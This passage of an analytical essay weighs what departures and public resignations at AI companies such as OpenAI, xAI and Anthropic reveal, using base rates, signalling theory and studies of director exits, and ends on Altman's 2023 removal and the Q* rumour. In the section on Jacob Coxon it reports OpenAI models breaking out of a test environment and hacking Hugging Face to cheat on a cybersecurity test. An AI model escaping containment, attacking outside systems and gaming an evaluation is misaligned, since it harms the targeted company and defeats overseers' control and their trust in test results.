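All of these calculations depend on the reference class, the group whose departure rate is used as the base rate. A head of safety who resigns is an employee, a safety researcher, an executive and perhaps a co-founder, and each of those groups has a different departure rate.

The 智东西 article counted at least 11 senior executives and project leaders who left OpenAI between April and the middle of July 2026. Three of them announced their exits in a single week: the head of safety systems, the chief futurist, and Fidji Simo, the second most powerful person in the company. Whether 11 is a lot depends on how many people at OpenAI the reporter would have counted as senior. At an annual departure rate of 18 percent, we would expect one or two people to leave in that time from a group of 30, and ten or eleven from a group of 200. The article doesn't give the size of the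 group, and including project leaders as well as executives makes it larger by an unknown amount.

Eleven departures are probably more than chance would produce, but they have a fairly clear cause. Executives tend to leave when their jobs shrink, regardless of what the models can do. 智东西 attributed the departures to a change of strategy, in which OpenAI cut back video, hardware and science projects to concentrate on products that earn money. When the data-centre chief left in August, OpenAI had already divided most of the job among three other executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. Simo left for health reasons.

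Counts of co-founders look even more dramatic, but OpenAI's founders left slightly more slowly than recent recruits have. In August 2024, after John Schulman left, Fortune (2024) reported that three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained. If founders had left at the same 18 percent a year as recent recruits, about two would have remained after the company's almost nine years.

All eleven people who founded xAI with Elon Musk in 2023 had reportedly left by March 28, 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). With annual turnover of 18 percent, the chance of losing all eleven within three years is about 1 in 6,000, so ordinary turnover can't explain it. One of them, Greg Yang, stepped down after being diagnosed with Lyme disease, according to Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026).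 Most of the others left in the weeks after Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February.

xAI is a useful case because some of what was wrong soon came out. In mid-March, with nine of the eleven gone, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and admitted that its coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. An outsider who had inferred from the February departures that something was wrong at xAI would have been right. An outsider who had inferred that the founders had seen a frighteningly powerful model would have had it backwards.

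At Thinking Machines Lab, the company that OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. The count excludes Sam Schoenholz. He left for OpenAI in the same week as two of the four, but he was part of the "founding team" and not officially a co-founder, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*.

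Departure rates for ordinary staff are a poor guide to how often founders leave, because founders usually own more of the company and have more say in running it. Anthropic's founders have an unusually strong reason to stay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share-listing documents that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company until enough of them leave. It is much rarer for someone to give up that control than for an engineer to change jobs, so outsiders would have reason to ask why a founder left.

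### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

The best-known claim of an abnormal loss of safety staff came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that only about 16 were left by late August. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

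At 18 percent a year, a group of 30 should lose three or four people in eight months. If people left independently at that rate, the chance of losing 14 or more would be about 1 in 40,000. If safety researchers normally left twice as often as their colleagues, the chance would still be under 2 percent.

The 30 and the 16 are estimates by one former employee, Kokotajlo, who was a critic of the company. But published names support much of his count. Goldman listed eight people who left besides Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling superhuman AI. If only those ten had left, the chance would be about 0.4 percent. Adding Kokotajlo and two people listed in Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* brings the total to 13, though one of them worked on policy and might not belong to the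 30. OpenAI's spokesperson, as quoted by Goldman, defended the company's safety record and did not address the number.

The rest of OpenAI left at a much lower rate than the safety researchers, nearly half of whom left. When the board removed Altman in November 2023, almost the whole staff signed a letter supporting him. Sherwood News had an analytics firm track the 702 signers, and by September 2024 only 41 of them, or 6 percent, had left. The signers are a biased sample, since several of the best-known leavers had not signed, and the count may miss recent departures because public profiles lag behind events. But OpenAI had roughly 770 employees at the time, so even if everyone who didn't sign had also left, the company would have lost only about 14 percent of its staff.

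If Kokotajlo was roughly right, something was pushing out safety researchers in particular. The 1 in 40,000 figure makes ordinary turnover a very unlikely explanation, but it doesn't identify the cause. A secret test result is one possible cause, but others were public. When Leike resigned, he said publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the superalignment team, and the board members most concerned with AGI safety had lost their seats the previous November.

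Kokotajlo's explanation fits these public causes better than it fits a secret. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he said. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." He believed that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unprepared for it, and suspected that the others felt the same, but could not speak for all of them. Leike, Schulman and at least one other went to Anthropic, which trains the same kind of models. They seem to have thought OpenAI was the wrong place to do this work, and they probably would not have joined Anthropic if they had seen something that made all such work look intolerable.

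OpenAI's safety staff knew the company's safety work from the inside. If nearly half of them thought it no longer worth staying for, outsiders had good reason to doubt the company's commitment to that work, but much less reason to suspect a particular hidden danger.

Other writers also broadened the estimate as they repeated it. Kokotajlo had counted only people working on long-term risks, and Goldman noted that others at OpenAI worked on the safety of its current models. By October, Sherwood News had described it as "half of the entire AI safety research team", and Fortune (2024) as around half the "safety-focused staff". All three articles relied on Kokotajlo's estimate. The October Fortune article also reported that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, and moving its members to other teams. Most members of a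 disbanded team may stay at the company, so the number of people who left a team can exceed the number who left the company.

### The reasons people give

Money explains many departures. Meta has reportedly offered researchers packages of up to $300 million over four years, according to The Next Web. Nolan reported in 2025 that OpenAI had countered offers from Sutskever's new company with retention bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in additional shares. Even very large sums don't always keep people for long. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer and part of a team from the start-up Character.ai, but Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, as Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported. Two days later, John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic. DeepMind lost two of its most famous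 researchers in one week, but their departures may reflect hiring by rivals rather than anything specific to DeepMind.

Timing matters as well as price. Shares in a company about to list on the stock market can soon be sold for cash, and current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that such shares at OpenAI and Anthropic were drawing people away. Anthropic's leaders noticed this too, and the company was asking job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Younger companies also lose people this way. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the January 2026 departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", although frustration over the company's product plans may have contributed.

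Others leave to start companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found one now valued at $5.1 billion. Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers left Google together in August 2026 to found another. Zeki's founder told Nolan that people who set up their own companies end up "bringing some of their friends with them", so outsiders can mistake one person's plan for a group protest. Murati recruited 20 people from OpenAI before announcing Thinking Machines.

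Illness and exhaustion are common reasons too. Weng said being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health, and days later The Information reported that she was going back to OpenAI. She may have left for both reasons. People sometimes disagree about who ended the job. When Barret Zoph moved from Thinking Machines to OpenAI in January, Murati told her staff that the company had dismissed him, while OpenAI said it had spent weeks arranging to hire him.

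Even a departure for money can reveal something about what a researcher expects from AI. Axios found that some researchers want to make their money now because they expect AI to take over much of their work and weaken their bargaining power. A researcher who leaves for a bigger pay package for that reason expects fast progress, perhaps because of what she has seen of unreleased models. But she could have formed the same expectation from the companies' public claims, and she would probably have taken the money anyway.

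When an AI company restricts what its researchers publish, outsiders learn less about its work and more of its researchers leave. DeepMind introduced a stricter review of papers and a six-month embargo on some of them, reportedly to keep useful ideas from competitors. Zeki's researchers think this may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI.

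## What a public resignation shows

Most people who leave an AI company post a polite note or nothing at all. A few announce that they are leaving because they think the work is dangerous, and some give up money to do so. Outsiders can learn more from these resignations than from a turnover rate, because they know what the person said and roughly what the person gave up.

### What a sacrifice proves

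The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a costly act can make a claim believable. Every job applicant claims to be able, so an employer learns nothing from the claim. Education can separate able applicants from the rest even if it teaches them nothing, provided it costs the able less. In Spence's example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and the others are worth 1. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 in effort and money, and costs the others 1. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. An able worker spends 0.75 to raise her pay by 1, so she studies. A less able worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so he doesn't, and the employer can treat 1.5 units of education as proof of ability. If the employer required only 0.8 units, both would study, and the employer could no longer tell them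 apart by their education.

A resignation can be a costly signal, an act that persuades because someone who did not mean it would lose too much by doing it. Suppose an engineer will lose shares worth $400,000 if she quits now. If she only wanted attention, and valued it at $100,000, she would stay. If she believed she was helping to build something that could kill people, and would pay $1 million to have no part in it, she would quit. If she stood to lose only $50,000, she would quit even if she only wanted attention. A warning is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether it is true or false.

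When a researcher gives up her shares and resigns in public over the danger of AI, her sacrifice is evidence that she is sincere, but it doesn't show why she is worried. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 40 are not really worried about AI, 50 are worried because of public information, and 10 are worried because of a hidden fact. Suppose also that 1 percent of the unworried and 10 percent of each worried group would resign this way. We would then expect 0.4 resignations from the unworried, 5 from those worried by public information, and 1 from those who know a hidden fact. The chance that a researcher who resigns this way is sincere is therefore 6 in 6.4, or 94 percent, up from 60 percent before she resigned. The chance that she knows a hidden fact rises only from 10 to 16 percent.

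A bigger sacrifice would hardly strengthen the evidence that a resigning researcher knows a hidden fact. Even if no unworried researcher ever made that sacrifice, the chance would be only 17 percent, because 10 of the 60 worried researchers know a hidden fact. It would be higher only if hidden facts made people more willing to quit than public ones do. If 20 percent of those who know a hidden fact would resign, instead of 10 percent, the chance becomes 27 percent. That may well be realistic, since a fresh and specific shock can move people more than an old worry, but it is an assumption about psychology that the value of the shares doesn't help us check.

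Giving up her shares also doesn't show that every claim in the engineer's resignation letter is true. Once she has given them up, she can add another alarming claim without losing anything more, unless it is specific enough for her former colleagues to contradict.

### Leaving and protesting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman, another economist, distinguished two responses to an organisation in decline. Exit means leaving, and voice means complaining in the hope of changing things. Exit carries little information, because a firm that loses customers can see that something is wrong but has to guess what. Complaints give the details but are easy to ignore when everyone knows the speaker will stay. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people put off leaving and try voice for longer.

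A public resignation combines exit and voice. Leaving gives outsiders a reason to believe the person is sincere, but they can learn about the inside of the company only from what the person says.

Hirschman also saw that exit works differently when an organisation's product affects everyone. A customer who dislikes a brand of car can buy another and forget about the first, but a researcher who fears that AI will escape human control still faces that risk after she quits. Hirschman argued that members of such organisations often stay because they believe things would be worse without them, and that this belief can grow stronger as the organisation gets worse. When they do leave, they tend to keep pushing for change from outside.

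Before he resigned from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon talked to many colleagues, and he told TIME that most of them agreed about the risks. The interview also appears in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. He said they stayed because of a kind of fatalism. They took the race as given and thought the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible. If he is right, outsiders should not assume that people who stay at Anthropic think the company's course is safe.

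Coxon spoke out before he resigned. 金融界's *到明年底，AI可能已经失控”！Anthropic研究员辞职并退出行业* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, listed him among more than 1,000 researchers who had asked governments for a way to slow AI development worldwide if self-improving models showed signs of getting out of control. Dario Amodei, his chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had also signed. Coxon's resignation two months before his shares vested was much better evidence of how strongly he felt than his signature, because an Anthropic employee risked little by signing a statement that his own chief executive had signed.

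### Jacob Coxon's account

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, studied mathematics at Cambridge and then spent about three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He told the Wall Street Journal that he moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because it was known for its work on safety, and that he found those efforts earnest (Ramkumar (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears*). But he had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

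He made the argument in seven posts on the evening of September 8, most of which NDTV reproduced. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and said that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He closed by urging researchers at the companies to ask for different conditions instead of just carrying on with their work.

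TIME asked Coxon what he had seen that made him walk away. He said there had been no single breakthrough, but it was "obvious that things are speeding up" and "they're not under control". His example of the speed was mathematics, where OpenAI had just resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by running about 10,000 copies of an AI agent at once for 88 hours. His example of the lack of control was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked the company to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Both events were public by the time he gave the interview.

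This is a poor match for the headlines about what Coxon "saw", which suggest an event behind closed doors. Much of what he said about the next models is a poor match too. He wrote that they would soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power and resources, and gave as his reason that "we have all witnessed the progress in each of these domains". He told the Wall Street Journal that on the present course "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He offered these forecasts as extensions of a trend that everyone could see. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, summarising his WIRED interview, reported that he did not consider current systems an immediate threat to civilisation.

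His forecasts may still have drawn on things that outsiders could not see. A pretraining researcher works with loss curves, which neither company had published when he left. In December, Anthropic published a chart that included unreleased models. The earliest of these dates from August, his last full month at the company, and he may well have known about it. So Coxon very probably knew hidden facts about how fast models were improving, and they may have made him more confident that progress was speeding up. It is reasonable to take his forecast more seriously for that reason. But someone who followed only the public news in the summer of 2026 could have reached the same two conclusions, and Coxon relied on public events when he explained his own.

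Coxon was milder about Anthropic's conduct than his first post suggests, since he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He told Mills that a company under pressure might come to "skip steps in the oversight process", and he thought that a sometimes excessive fear of OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead. These statements are compatible with his charge that neither company acts responsibly, if taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. Amrith Ramkumar, who interviewed him for the Wall Street Journal, understood him that way. He said in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that Coxon "wasn't knocking Anthropic" but thought that private companies competing with each other and with China could not do this safely.

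Coxon did say that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press and "express fear privately", a factual claim that an insider is in a much better position to make than an outsider. He also told TIME that people at Anthropic debated the risks openly. OpenAI, he said, was more guarded, partly because its staff leaked more, and this made it harder to tell what its executives really thought. Both remarks are about the opinions of people at the companies, so they give outsiders a reason to discount reassuring interviews with executives, but no reason to suspect a particular accident or test result.

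### How much he gave up

Anyone who resigns loses unvested shares, but Coxon unusually received no Anthropic shares for four months he had already worked, when he could have secured them by waiting until November. Mills noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had done so after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested. Coxon also left the industry, and for a 27-year-old with his experience, the lost salary and shares of later years could easily exceed the grant he gave up.

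He still had shares in OpenAI, which was preparing to list at a reported value of more than $1 trillion, and they must have made the loss easier to bear. They also gave him a reason to keep quiet, since a ban on improving models would presumably hurt OpenAI's share price. He may also benefit from the attention. He told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed forecasts of how AI may develop, and being well known would help him reach the public. None of this makes it likely that he was insincere, since a researcher who cared mainly about money or fame could have collected the shares due in November before posting the same thread.

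He may have had reasons other than secret knowledge for not waiting two months. He thought things might be out of control by the end of 2027, which left little time even if the danger was only a trend. Leaving early also made him more believable, and he used it that way, telling Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." In Spence's theory, too, a student may take a degree precisely because employers will notice it, and the degree still shows that she could manage the effort.

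### Objections, and the company's response

Some critics suspect that warnings of catastrophe are a form of advertising. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, has argued that companies like Anthropic exaggerate the danger to promote their models and win favorable regulation. Ramkumar told PBS News Hour that Coxon's exit counts against this suspicion because he no longer works for a company that would benefit. A commentary in Fortune (2026), otherwise critical of Coxon, agreed that giving up his shares protected him from the charge that he stood to make millions.

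The same commentary criticized him for proposing little and for addressing his main call to action to other researchers. That is only partly fair, since he mentioned a temporary ban and told TIME that the leading companies should at least agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, the use of powerful AI to build still more powerful AI. He could also be right about the danger without knowing how to remove it.

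Others pointed to his short time at Anthropic and to his job. The blogger paddo collected these complaints in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). According to one report, Coxon joined only in July, and some critics put his stay at six weeks. Coxon, who surely knew, said four months. NDTV overstated his time at Anthropic as three years. The dispute matters less for his warning, which rests on three years at two companies, than for his remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. Four months in pretraining is long enough to learn how quickly the models are improving, but gives little time to find out whether another team has skipped a safety test. Critics who say he knew too little to warn the public should also discount the reassuring part of his account.

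A second article in Fortune (2026) observed that people more senior than Coxon had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and that the new element was the size of the audience. Paddo counted 169 million views for Coxon's first post by September 13, against about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. But Leike, as a head of the superalignment team, was better placed to know about OpenAI's safety work than Coxon was to know about Anthropic's.

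The computer scientist and author Cal Newport raises the objection that bears most directly on sincerity and knowledge. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was only months from runaway self-improvement, which did not happen in that time. Nothing in his account suggests that the engineer was lying. People inside a company can share a mistaken belief, and working among others who hold it may make them more confident without making them better informed. The episode does not show that Coxon is wrong, since the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023, but it does show that an insider's argument still needs to be checked even when he is known to be sincere.

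TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that Anthropic had issued no corporate response by September 9. Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets, as paddo recorded. On September 13 Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Two of Coxon's colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, had backed him within a day.

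Amodei and Coxon still disagreed about what to do. In his essay on pacing AI development, published the day before the CNN interview, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had suggested a temporary halt of this kind. Paddo concluded that confirmation by people still at Anthropic turned a resignation into a disclosure. It did disclose what staff believed, but neither Coxon nor the colleagues who supported him disclosed a secret incident or test result.

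### Other resignations, by stated reason

Coxon's resignation belongs to a series, and the people in it left for different reasons.

Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, including on tests for dangerous capabilities. In late January 2025, he announced on social media that he had left. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development and that no company had a solution to the alignment problem. He thought that rivals that cut corners could put pressure on even a company that wanted to be responsible. This is a judgement about the industry, and it closely resembles Coxon's. Adler had left in mid-November, about ten weeks before he posted. His post appeared on the day that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, sent American technology shares tumbling, so a reader could easily have connected his departure with that news. Outsiders who want to know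 what was happening when someone quit need the date of the departure, which may be well before the date of the post.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, 2026, with a letter to his colleagues that he also made public. The line that spread most widely was "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that he gave no specific reason for leaving but said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The letter says he had noticed this difficulty in himself, in the company and in society at large, though a suspicious reader could take the quoted words alone as a hint at misconduct. He also wrote that the peril came from a series of connected crises, not only from AI or biological weapons, a passage that The Independent and others reported. Gizmodo traced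 his footnote about a "poly-crisis" to a philosophy book whose subtitle includes the phrase "CosmoErotic Humanism".

Sharma probably had the best view of Anthropic's safety work of anyone in this series, but he was the least specific. His letter fits about equally well with his knowing a hidden fact, having reached a judgement about Anthropic, or wanting to do something else with his life (he hoped to study poetry), so it should change an outsider's view very little.

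Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week, as the company began to test advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in an essay for the New York Times. People had confided in the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knew how to prevent. She expected OpenAI to follow its rules at first but worried that it would later break them. She was objecting to the company's conduct, but that conduct was public because OpenAI had announced the advertisements itself.

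| Person and company | Made public | Work | Main reason given | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | January 2025 | Safety research | A race to build AGI with no solution to alignment | A judgement |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | Head of safeguards research | A world in several crises, and the difficulty of acting on one's values | A judgement, with a vague remark about conduct |
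| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February 2026 | Research on building and pricing models | Advertising in ChatGPT | A dispute about publicly known conduct |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Pretraining | A race to self-improving AI that no company can run safely | A judgement, and a report of what colleagues say in private |

None of the four said that a company was hiding a dangerous test result or an incident. Entrepreneur accurately described the departures of February 2026 as researchers raising alarms on their way out, but grouping them together might lead readers to count Sharma and Hitzig as two witnesses to one danger. They worked at different companies and complained of different things, so neither complaint supports the other. Hitzig's essay about advertising in ChatGPT, for example, makes it no more likely that Anthropic's models are unsafe. Adler and Coxon do agree, although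 they may have formed their views partly from the same public arguments.

### What else bears on the reading

A resignation is better evidence about matters the person worked on. Coxon's background makes him worth hearing on the speed of progress, and Sharma would be worth hearing on safeguards if he chose to be specific.

When a person's fears are older than the job, the job is less likely to be their source. Coxon chose Anthropic for its reputation on safety, so he was already concerned when he arrived. He told TIME that it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" that the whole thing might go wrong, which sounds like a change in how he felt about facts he already knew. His views did shift somewhat, since he trained models for three years and now regrets it, but his worry seems to have grown gradually. A public change of mind would be more telling. If a researcher had spent years arguing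 that the risks were exaggerated, and resigned in alarm four months after she gained access to unreleased models, outsiders would have good reason to ask what had changed her mind.

**The next employer.** Leike's move to Anthropic suggested that he objected to OpenAI in particular, while a researcher who leaves the industry may object to all of it. Coxon made both kinds of move in 2026. In the spring he left OpenAI for Anthropic, partly over safety, and hardly anyone outside noticed. In September he left Anthropic and the industry, and more than 100 million people read about it. Outsiders might learn more about OpenAI from his move in the spring, when he had just spent years there and chose to work elsewhere.

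People who still work at a company have more to lose by supporting a former colleague than by ignoring him, so their support is some evidence for the specific claims they support. Hubinger and Marks could confirm that people at Anthropic fear for humanity because they are free to give that opinion, but they could not as easily have confirmed a secret test result. Silence from former colleagues is therefore weaker evidence against a claim about confidential matters than against one they could discuss freely.

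### What a leaver may not be free to say

Every interpretation so far relies on the reasons people gave for resigning. Employees of AI companies owe a duty of confidentiality, so they may have known more than they could lawfully say. A researcher who resigned over a secret test result might well omit it from her statement and cite public facts instead, which would make her resignation look just like one based on judgement alone.

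When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he said publicly that he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. Outsiders would have read that as a judgement. In June he told the New York Times that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without first getting approval from a joint safety board. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it. So Kokotajlo had left knowing a fact about conduct that was hidden from outsiders, but it concerned a fairly ordinary breach of procedure from more than a year earlier, not a terrifying new model.

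A duty of confidentiality explains why a person would keep quiet about a hidden fact, but it does not explain as well why he would deny knowing one. Coxon could have declined to discuss what he saw at Anthropic. Instead, he said that no single breakthrough drove him out and that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. If he did know of something of that kind, he misled two news organisations as part of a campaign to convince people of the danger, which is unlikely. His denials do not rule out other causes for concern. He could have seen several small worrying results, and a company can make a serious mistake about safety without doing it to beat a competitor. His statement about compromising safety also concerned Anthropic, where he spent four months, not OpenAI, where he spent most of his career.

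Journalists can narrow the possible interpretations of a resignation by asking the person who resigned questions she can answer without revealing secrets. For example, they can ask whether she would have resigned if she had known only what the public knows. If she says yes, outsiders can examine the public facts. If she says no, or that she can't answer, she hasn't disclosed any test results, but a regulator with the power to inspect the company would have a good reason to do so.

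## Sudden changes at the top, and the removal of Sam Altman

When a director or chief executive suddenly leaves a frontier AI company, outsiders have very few cases to compare it with, whereas ordinary listed companies provide thousands. Listed companies have to tell shareholders when a director leaves, and serious trouble often becomes public within a year or two, through corrected accounts or a lawsuit, so researchers can check whether the departure was a warning.

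### Directors who leave before bad news

Independent directors sit on a company's board without working for the company. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, followed 16,497 of them at 2,282 American companies from 1999 to 2010. In an average year, 7.5 percent of them left, and just over a third of the companies lost at least one.

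Most of the departures had ordinary reasons. Directors over 69 left at about three times the rate of younger ones, and those who had been missing meetings left at more than twice the usual rate. Departures also rose by about a quarter in the year after a change of chief executive. The researchers used facts like these, along with the company's results, to build a statistical model of how likely each director was to stay another year. They called a departure a surprise if the predicted chance of staying was above 75 percent, and about 30 percent of departures met that definition.

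The expected departures predicted nothing. After a surprise departure, however, a company was somewhat more likely to get into trouble within twelve months.

| Event in the next twelve months | Average chance | Added by a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of accounts after suspected fraud or other irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
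| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a takeover that investors disliked | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

A surprise departure therefore raises the chance of some kind of trouble from about 19 percent to about 22 percent. That is a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.2, lower than the 1.5 in the example of Farah, the safety researcher. Someone who predicted trouble after every surprise departure would be wrong almost four times out of five.

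Losing a good director might itself cause trouble, because the executives then have less supervision. To test this, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at 124 directors who died in office, since these directors didn't leave because they expected trouble. Overall, the researchers found no significant rise in trouble after the deaths. They concluded that directors who leave by choice often see trouble coming, and go to protect their reputations or to avoid the extra work. The test isn't conclusive, because with so few deaths it could miss a moderate effect, and the researchers found weak evidence that extreme falls in the share price became more likely after a death.

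Directors seldom explain any of this when they leave. In a smaller sample of departures with exact announcement dates, only two of the directors who left unexpectedly said they disagreed with management. Most of the others gave no reason or a personal one, such as too many commitments. Share prices fell by 0.4 to 0.7 percent around the announcement of a surprise departure. The shares then lagged those of other companies by a further 0.3 to 0.4 percent a month for a year, so investors had apparently reacted too little at first.

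These results give some support to treating a director's polite exit from an AI company as a warning, though the effect there could be larger or smaller. Independent directors of a listed company see its accounts and hear about its legal problems, and the bad events in the study were mostly of that kind. A director of an AI company may never hear about a worrying test result. The model also did not account for illnesses or divorces, so some of the departures it failed to predict were probably unrelated to the company. Including those would make the other unexpected departures look less informative than they were.

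In November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive rather than resigning themselves, and outsiders spent a week guessing why. Several of the people involved have since testified under oath, so we can compare those guesses with their accounts.

### Four explanations in five days

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman with a few minutes' warning. The directors wrote that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that they had lost confidence in him, but they gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest. By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board stepped down, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors behind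 the dismissal, also signed. Altman had his job back by Wednesday.

Outsiders had four main explanations for Altman's removal: dishonesty, commercial strategy, a dispute over safety, and a breakthrough in what OpenAI's models could do. These could overlap, since Altman might, for example, have been less than candid about a breakthrough.

The board itself had accused Altman of something close to dishonesty, and this deserved a lot of weight. Companies seldom give an unflattering reason for a departure, so a board that gives one probably means it. Suppose a reader first thought each of the four explanations equally likely to be the main reason. Suppose also that a board acting over dishonesty would say so publicly 30 percent of the time, and a board acting for another reason would make the same accusation 2 percent of the time. The statement would then have a likelihood ratio of 15, and the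 probability that dishonesty was the main reason would rise from 25 to 83 percent. But the board's wording was vague, and people looked for something more concrete behind it.

A dispute over commercial strategy was an obvious possible explanation for Altman's removal. Earlier that month he had announced a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, and custom versions of ChatGPT at a conference for developers. He was also seeking billions from Middle Eastern state funds for an AI chip venture, which Sutskever and his allies opposed. Reporters who knew the company well described the conference as the point when opposition to his strategy reached a crisis. Altman and Sutskever also had a personal quarrel, since Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October.

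The case that a safety dispute led to Altman's removal rested mainly on how OpenAI was governed. The nonprofit board existed so that it could overrule the business, and it could fire the chief executive if it thought he was selling dangerous technology too quickly. The staff had also disagreed about safety for years. But Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive that weekend, denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

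### The rumour about Q*

The theory that OpenAI had made a breakthrough spread before anyone had published evidence for it. On the Monday after Altman's removal, Fast Company ran an article about a "popular theory on X" that OpenAI's researchers had come closer to artificial general intelligence than anyone knew. Pixel Envy's blog post *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* criticized the article because its only source was the posts on X.

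By early Thursday there seemed to be evidence for the theory. Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before the firing about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. According to two anonymous sources, whose account Hetzner (2023) relayed in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, a secret project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") had produced a system that could solve grade-school mathematics. Hetzner also noted that Altman had said, the day before his dismissal, that four times in OpenAI's history, most recently "in the last couple of weeks", he had been in the room when its researchers pushed back "the veil of ignorance".

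The original Reuters report was more cautious than most retellings. In the version published by The Express Tribune, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, the sources described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances, and Reuters had not been able to see it. Accounts also differed on a message that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had sent to staff. One source said it acknowledged both Q* and a letter, while a company spokesperson said it only alerted employees to certain news stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

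A source told The Verge, contradicting Reuters, that the board never received a letter about a breakthrough and that research progress played no part in the firing. Pixel Envy pointed out that this was one source against two, but what each source could know matters more than the count. A researcher who had watched a colleague write a letter could honestly believe that it had reached the directors, and only someone close to the directors would know that it hadn't. A few days later, the journalist Casey Newton also reported, in Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, that the board had never received a letter about Q*, or a second letter that Elon Musk had posted, supposedly from OpenAI staff, accusing Altman and Brockman of deceit.

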